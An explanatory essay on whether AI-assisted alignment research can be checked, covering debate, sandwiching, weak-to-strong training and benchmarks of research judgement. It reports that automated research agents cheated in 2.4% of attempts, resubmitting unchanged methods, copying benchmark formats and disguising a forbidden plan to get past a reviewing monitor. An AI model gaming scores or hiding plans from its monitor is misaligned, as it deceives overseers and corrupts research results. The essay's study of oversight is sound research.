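| The answer arrives later | Within days | Within months for an experiment's result, perhaps never for its importance | After decades, if at all |
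| Cases repeat | Every day | Often, but the AI systems keep changing | Rarely |
| Failure is cheap | Yes, during testing | Yes for a wasted project, no for a dangerous system judged safe | Often not |
| Outside assessors have something to compare with | Measurements | Some results, otherwise their own opinions | Mostly their own opinions |

Science has progressed despite long delays and wrong opinions. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, a substance that most nineteenth-century physicists thought carried light. Physicists eventually abandoned the idea because of experiments and a better theory, and the mistake did little damage in the meantime. But an over-optimistic safety assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous system before anyone found the error.

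### The case that checking is easier than producing

Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, argued in *Why I'm Optimistic About Our Alignment Approach* (2022) that evaluating work is generally easier than doing it. Buyers can tell a good phone from a bad one without being able to build either, and reviewing a scientific paper takes far less effort than writing it. If this holds for alignment research, people can direct an AI system more capable than they are, as long as they can recognise good work. They can also use other AI systems to help, and this help should improve as the systems do.

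Some evidence suggests that it works for code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticise programs written by other models. For naturally occurring errors, reviewers preferred its criticisms to those of human contractors 63% of the time. The critic also reported bugs that did not exist, but people working with it made this mistake less often than the critic alone.

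In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed a more ambitious method, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides who won. Suppose a judge has to check the total of 1,024 invoices but has time to read only one. The first debater states a total and a subtotal for each half. If the total is wrong and the subtotals add up to it, at least one subtotal must be wrong too, so an honest opponent can point to it. The first debater then has to split that half the same way, and after ten rounds the dispute is about a single invoice, which the judge reads.

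The method relies on the opponent to find the mistake, so the judge only has to check a few small sums and one document. The researchers proved a general version of this. A judge limited to quick calculations can check a written proof for any problem in a class called NP. With perfect debaters, the same judge could settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that mathematicians believe is much larger.

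On this view, the lack of a later measurement is less of a problem if every false answer contains a flaw that people can recognise once someone shows it to them. They then don't need to know the right answer in advance.

### The case that conceptual work lacks feedback

Leike's examples mostly come from areas where people later find out if an evaluation was wrong. If reviewers overrate a phone, for example, its buyers will soon be disappointed. In *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that some alignment research is much easier to evaluate than the rest. He is most optimistic about work that people can check by experiment or with formal methods such as proof checkers. Conceptual work, such as deciding what evidence would show that a future system is trustworthy, can't be checked in either way. Carlsmith suggests first doing a huge amount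 of the checkable research, then using it to help automate the rest safely.

Bowkis and colleagues are less optimistic because training on human approval teaches a system to produce work that looks right to people, so the remaining errors tend to be ones that reviewers miss. An AI system may also make mistakes that no human would, and reviewers may not think to look for them. In one hypothetical example, a research agent tests whether a model behaves well when unobserved, but names the test file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test to the model.

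They also argue that an assessment can be wrong even if every study in it is sound. Suppose a test gives a reassuring result for 90% of safe systems and 30% of dangerous ones, and that the two kinds are equally likely before testing. If ten independent tests all give reassuring results, the chance that the system is dangerous is about 1 in 59,000.

Now suppose all ten tests rest on the same assumption about how models work, and there is a 10% chance that this assumption is false, in which case dangerous systems pass as often as safe ones. The chance that the system is dangerous is then about 1 in 11, and no number of further tests based on the same assumption would reduce it much. A reviewer who checked the ten studies one at a time would find nothing wrong with any of them.

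This is a serious problem for debate. Unlike an invoice total, a safety assessment can be wrong even when every part of it is right, because someone may have combined the parts incorrectly. An opponent could still point out the shared assumption, but the judge would then have to decide how likely it is to be false, and experts may disagree about that as much as they did about the original question. Bowkis and colleagues accept that splitting up a question helps if people judge the parts better than the whole, but they say nobody knows how often this is true of alignment research.

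### Experiments that hide the answer from the judge

Researchers can test oversight methods on questions whose answers they know but the supervisor does not. One design, sandwiching, uses a model that knows more than the people supervising it but less than a group of experts. The supervisors try to get correct answers with the model's help, and researchers check those answers against the experts'. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues tried this in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) with difficult exam questions and questions about long texts that participants had little time to read. People who chatted with an unreliable model did substantially better than either the model alone or people working without it.

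Debate experiments often use the same arrangement. In the 2018 paper, the judge was a simple image classifier that had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. Its accuracy rose from 59% with random pixels to 89% when two debaters chose the pixels. Khan, Hughes and colleagues tested language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Only the debaters could read the story that the questions were about. Human judges answered 88% of the questions correctly after a debate and 60% without one. Weaker models acting as judges improved from 48% to 76%.

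In these tests, the judge lacks information that a debater can supply, such as a quotation from the story. A lack of information is easier to overcome than a lack of understanding. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues covered a wider range of tasks in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024). When only the debaters could read the text, judges did better with debate than when they answered directly, but the results were mixed when judges had the same information as the debaters. Safety research is closer to the second situation, because reviewers can read the whole proposal and still not know whether it is good.

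A third design, weak-to-strong training, asks whether a capable model can learn to do better than the flawed labels it learns from. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI introduced it in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They trained a small model on a task and used its answers, including the wrong ones, to train a larger model. They then measured

performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

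where the ceiling is the score of the larger model when it learns from correct answers. If the teacher scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the student reaches 84%, the student has recovered 80% of the gap. GPT-4 recovered nearly that much on language tasks with a teacher at the level of GPT-2, using a training method that let it disagree confidently with the teacher. In the experiment closest to how developers train chatbots, which predicted people's preferences between answers, simple weak-to-strong training recovered only about 10%.

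The researchers warned that their set-up may be easier than the real problem. GPT-4's training data included a great deal of text by people who could do these tasks, but no such text exists for tasks beyond human ability. A strong model may also learn and copy human errors more easily than the errors of a small model.

More recent studies have examined how well these methods work as the gap in ability grows. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels, Baek and colleagues had weaker models oversee stronger ones in four games. They measured ability in Elo points, the scale used to rate chess players. With a gap of 400 points, the overseer succeeded 52% of the time in a debate game, but only 9 to 14% of the time in the other three, one of which involved finding hidden flaws in code.

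Another 2025 paper, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, addresses a known weakness of debate. A dishonest debater can break a false claim into so many plausible steps that an honest opponent cannot find the faulty one without an impractical amount of computing. The paper's new rules let the honest side win with about as much computing as its opponent, as long as the answer does not depend on tiny changes in the estimated probabilities of the steps. A year later, Bowkis and colleagues, including Irving, still list combining correlated evidence as an unsolved problem.

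AI agents now do some of this research. Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* describes a study in which agents worked on weak-to-strong training, trying to improve a measure that human researchers had devised, the performance gap recovered. Bowkis and colleagues expect that agents will eventually define such measures too, and that a flaw in one would affect all the research that optimises it.

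### Ten failures that benchmarks can measure

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) deliberately chose problems that tests can measure. They gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 ten faults to reduce in small open models, including deception, made-up claims and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. The agents read the literature, proposed training methods, tried each method for about 30 minutes on one processor and saw its scores.

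The objective combined three to five benchmarks for each fault. The researchers scored a new method on each benchmark by the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model's score and a perfect score. They then took the geometric mean of the n results, which is the nth root of their product, so that an agent could not make up for failing one benchmark by doing well on the others. If a method closes 40% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third, the ordinary average is 27%, but the geometric mean is zero.

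Methods had to pass separate acceptance tests, and failed if they clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions. The researchers also hid one further benchmark for each fault from the agents, and the top-ranked method beat the untrained model on it in all ten cases. They then ran Petri, an auditing tool that puts a model through simulated conversations designed to bring out bad behaviour. The chosen methods improved the Petri results for almost every fault and conversation length. When the agents had only one benchmark to improve, the gains did not carry over to other tests.

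Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas on seven of the faults. Each researcher had up to eight hours to develop a method for one fault, which the team then implemented and scored in the same way. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead.

This does not show that the agents are better researchers. The agents could revise their methods after seeing the scores, while the human researchers submitted an idea and got no second attempt. The agents' result is also the best of about 150 scored methods, so part of it is luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both points. They treat the result as evidence that agents can find many promising methods for people to refine, not as a direct comparison. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results, which suggests that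 for these problems people contributed most by choosing the tests.

The team found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to get another chance at a higher score. Others imitated the format of a benchmark in their training data or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the program that reviewed it. None of these attempts became a reported result, but the agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection, and the 2.4% includes only the cheating that the monitor detected.

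In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on a Petri audit of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the released version, which had Anthropic's full alignment training. Sonnet 5 used Petri as its objective in this trial, so the 65% is weaker evidence than the Petri results for the small models. The released version's training also had to address many faults outside the ten.

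In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) calls tasks like these "number-go-up tasks", a term from Carlsmith's essay. People can delegate these tasks even to AI systems they do not fully trust, because the results are easy to verify. But people still have to decide which numbers are worth improving and why. A fault that nobody has noticed has no benchmark, and Chen and colleagues list this as the first way their approach could fail.

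### Ninety-two pairs of research proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested the skill of telling a good proposal for safety research from a worse one, which has no numerical measure. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for experiments, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored them from 1 to 5. Each proposal went to four researchers, who scored it alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores.

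At first, the experts agreed only slightly more often than the 50% expected by chance. When one researcher preferred one of two proposals, researchers from the other pair shared that preference 53% of the time. Discussion alone did not raise agreement, which was 49% afterwards. Agreement reached 68% only for judgements that researchers had revised after discussion and said they were strongly confident in. Baig and colleagues kept only these judgements, and only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points. They also limited how often any proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs.

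Other experts agree with the resulting labels an estimated 77% of the time. For many pairs, no other researcher had scored both proposals, so the estimate compares scores from different people. On the 50 pairs where one other researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

Claude Fable 5 was the best of the 19 models tested, matching 60% of the labels, and the worst matched 41%. Guessing would produce about the same range. A model that guesses on 92 pairs will score 50% on average, with a standard deviation of 5.2 percentage points, so the best of 19 independent guessers should score about 60% and the worst about 40%. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also scored near chance, although both were then among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

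However, some results suggest that Fable 5 was not just guessing. Its score rose from 48% to 60% when it spent more effort on reasoning, and by as much when it had to score proposals one at a time. It matched 69% of the labels on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. That implies it matched only about a quarter of the labels on the other 18 pairs, whose proposals answered the same question.

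Baig and colleagues found a likely reason for this. They had told the experts not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it. The models received the same instruction but still gave the question too much weight. When the researchers removed the question, the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 percentage points, so some of the models' poor results may come from a tendency that developers could correct. Swapping the order of the proposals also changed some models' stated preferences by up to 25 points, a fault that researchers can detect without expert labels.

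### Why an expert's label is a weaker reference

A measured protein structure can contain errors, but those errors do not depend on what the entrants believe. An expert's label is an opinion, and other experts may agree with it because they share a mistake.

Suppose two experts each choose the better proposal with probability a, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

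agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

An agreement of 77% corresponds to an accuracy of about 87% for each expert. But if a popular but false theory misled the whole field on one pair in five, so that each expert picked the worse proposal on those pairs 87% of the time, agreement would still be 77% while each expert would be right only 72% of the time. A model that always chose the better proposal would match only 72% of the labels, so it would appear worse than the experts, who match each other 77% of the time.

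Training a model on such labels would teach it the false theory. Baig and colleagues saw a milder version of this when they showed models examples of the experts' preferences. The models often looked for shortcuts, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked, instead of judging the new proposals on their merits.

The labels also may not be the experts' best opinions. Each researcher had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals alone, or six minutes each. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* doubted that either the people or the models had enough resources to reach a considered opinion. More time might have helped, because in 17% of disagreements one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one did not know of relevant earlier work.

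Other disagreements were about substance. In 23% of cases, the researchers had different beliefs about facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new models. An experiment could settle many of these. In another 21%, they weighed or combined a proposal's importance, novelty and chance of success differently. That is partly a choice about what research is for, and no later result would show who was right.

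### Other ways to score research judgement

Several groups have replaced the opinions of a few experts with a real-world outcome. *TastyBench* uses how quickly a paper gathers citations. The models it tested were poor at predicting this, but its developers suspect that citations are a flawed proxy. Papers can attract citations because their topic is fashionable, and a system that optimised for citations would learn to favour fashionable topics.

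In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked six models for research proposals based on papers available in 2025, then compared more than 90,000 proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions of human research but were far behind on concrete approaches. The test is blind because the 2026 papers did not exist when the literature snapshot ended. But it rewards predicting what people will do, so an excellent idea that nobody else had would score badly.

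*SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed 1,099 proposals from papers submitted to a machine-learning conference and used the reviewers' soundness scores as labels. It has far more cases than TASTE. The labels are still opinions, and the reviewers had read finished papers, so their scores may reflect how the work turned out as well as whether the plan was sound.

*TasteVal* (2026) comes closest to the scientific fields, because it scores judgements about experiments against the experiments' measured outcomes. The best model it tested did better than the human experts. The contrast with TASTE may be due as much to the type of research as to the scoring, since *TasteVal* can include only choices with measurable results. A model that is good at predicting which experiment will succeed may still be poor at judging which question matters.

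In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) found a gap of this kind when they compared AI systems with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies than the published ones but mostly failed to choose better questions.

### Goals that people can still set

People can often divide a question so that measurement settles part of it. Two reviewers who disagree about a proposal could each write down what they expect the experiment to find. If their predictions differ, they can run a small version of the experiment to see who was right. If their predictions match, they disagree about what the result is worth, and the people responsible for the research have to decide that openly. An AI system can then apply the priorities they choose, and its developers can check whether it did so correctly.

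Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing agents on finished research. An examiner gives an agent the notes and code from the middle of a project that ended after the agent's training data did, then compares what the agent does next with what the human team did. The project's outcome is already known, so the examiner need not rely on anyone's opinion of the agent's plan. Human reviewers can take a similar test, in which one team hides errors in a collection of papers and another tries to find them with AI help. As with faults planted in a program, the share they miss gives a rough estimate of how much a real review would miss.

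They also propose a way to test how well evidence has been combined, which debate does not handle well. One agent reads a large body of research and produces a few new studies meant to capture what it contains. A second agent sees only these studies and predicts the conclusions of the original papers. The more accurate the predictions, the higher the first agent's score. People would then have far less to read. But if the original papers share a false assumption, the first agent could repeat it in the new studies and still get a perfect score.

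Advisers on questions about the distant future can also make predictions for the next year, which someone can score. A government might give more weight to an adviser whose short-term forecasts have been accurate, but that skill may not extend to events 30 years away. Bowkis and colleagues point out the same gap in training AI systems on easier substitutes for the real task. Nobody can directly measure how well the skill carries over without a way to score the harder task.
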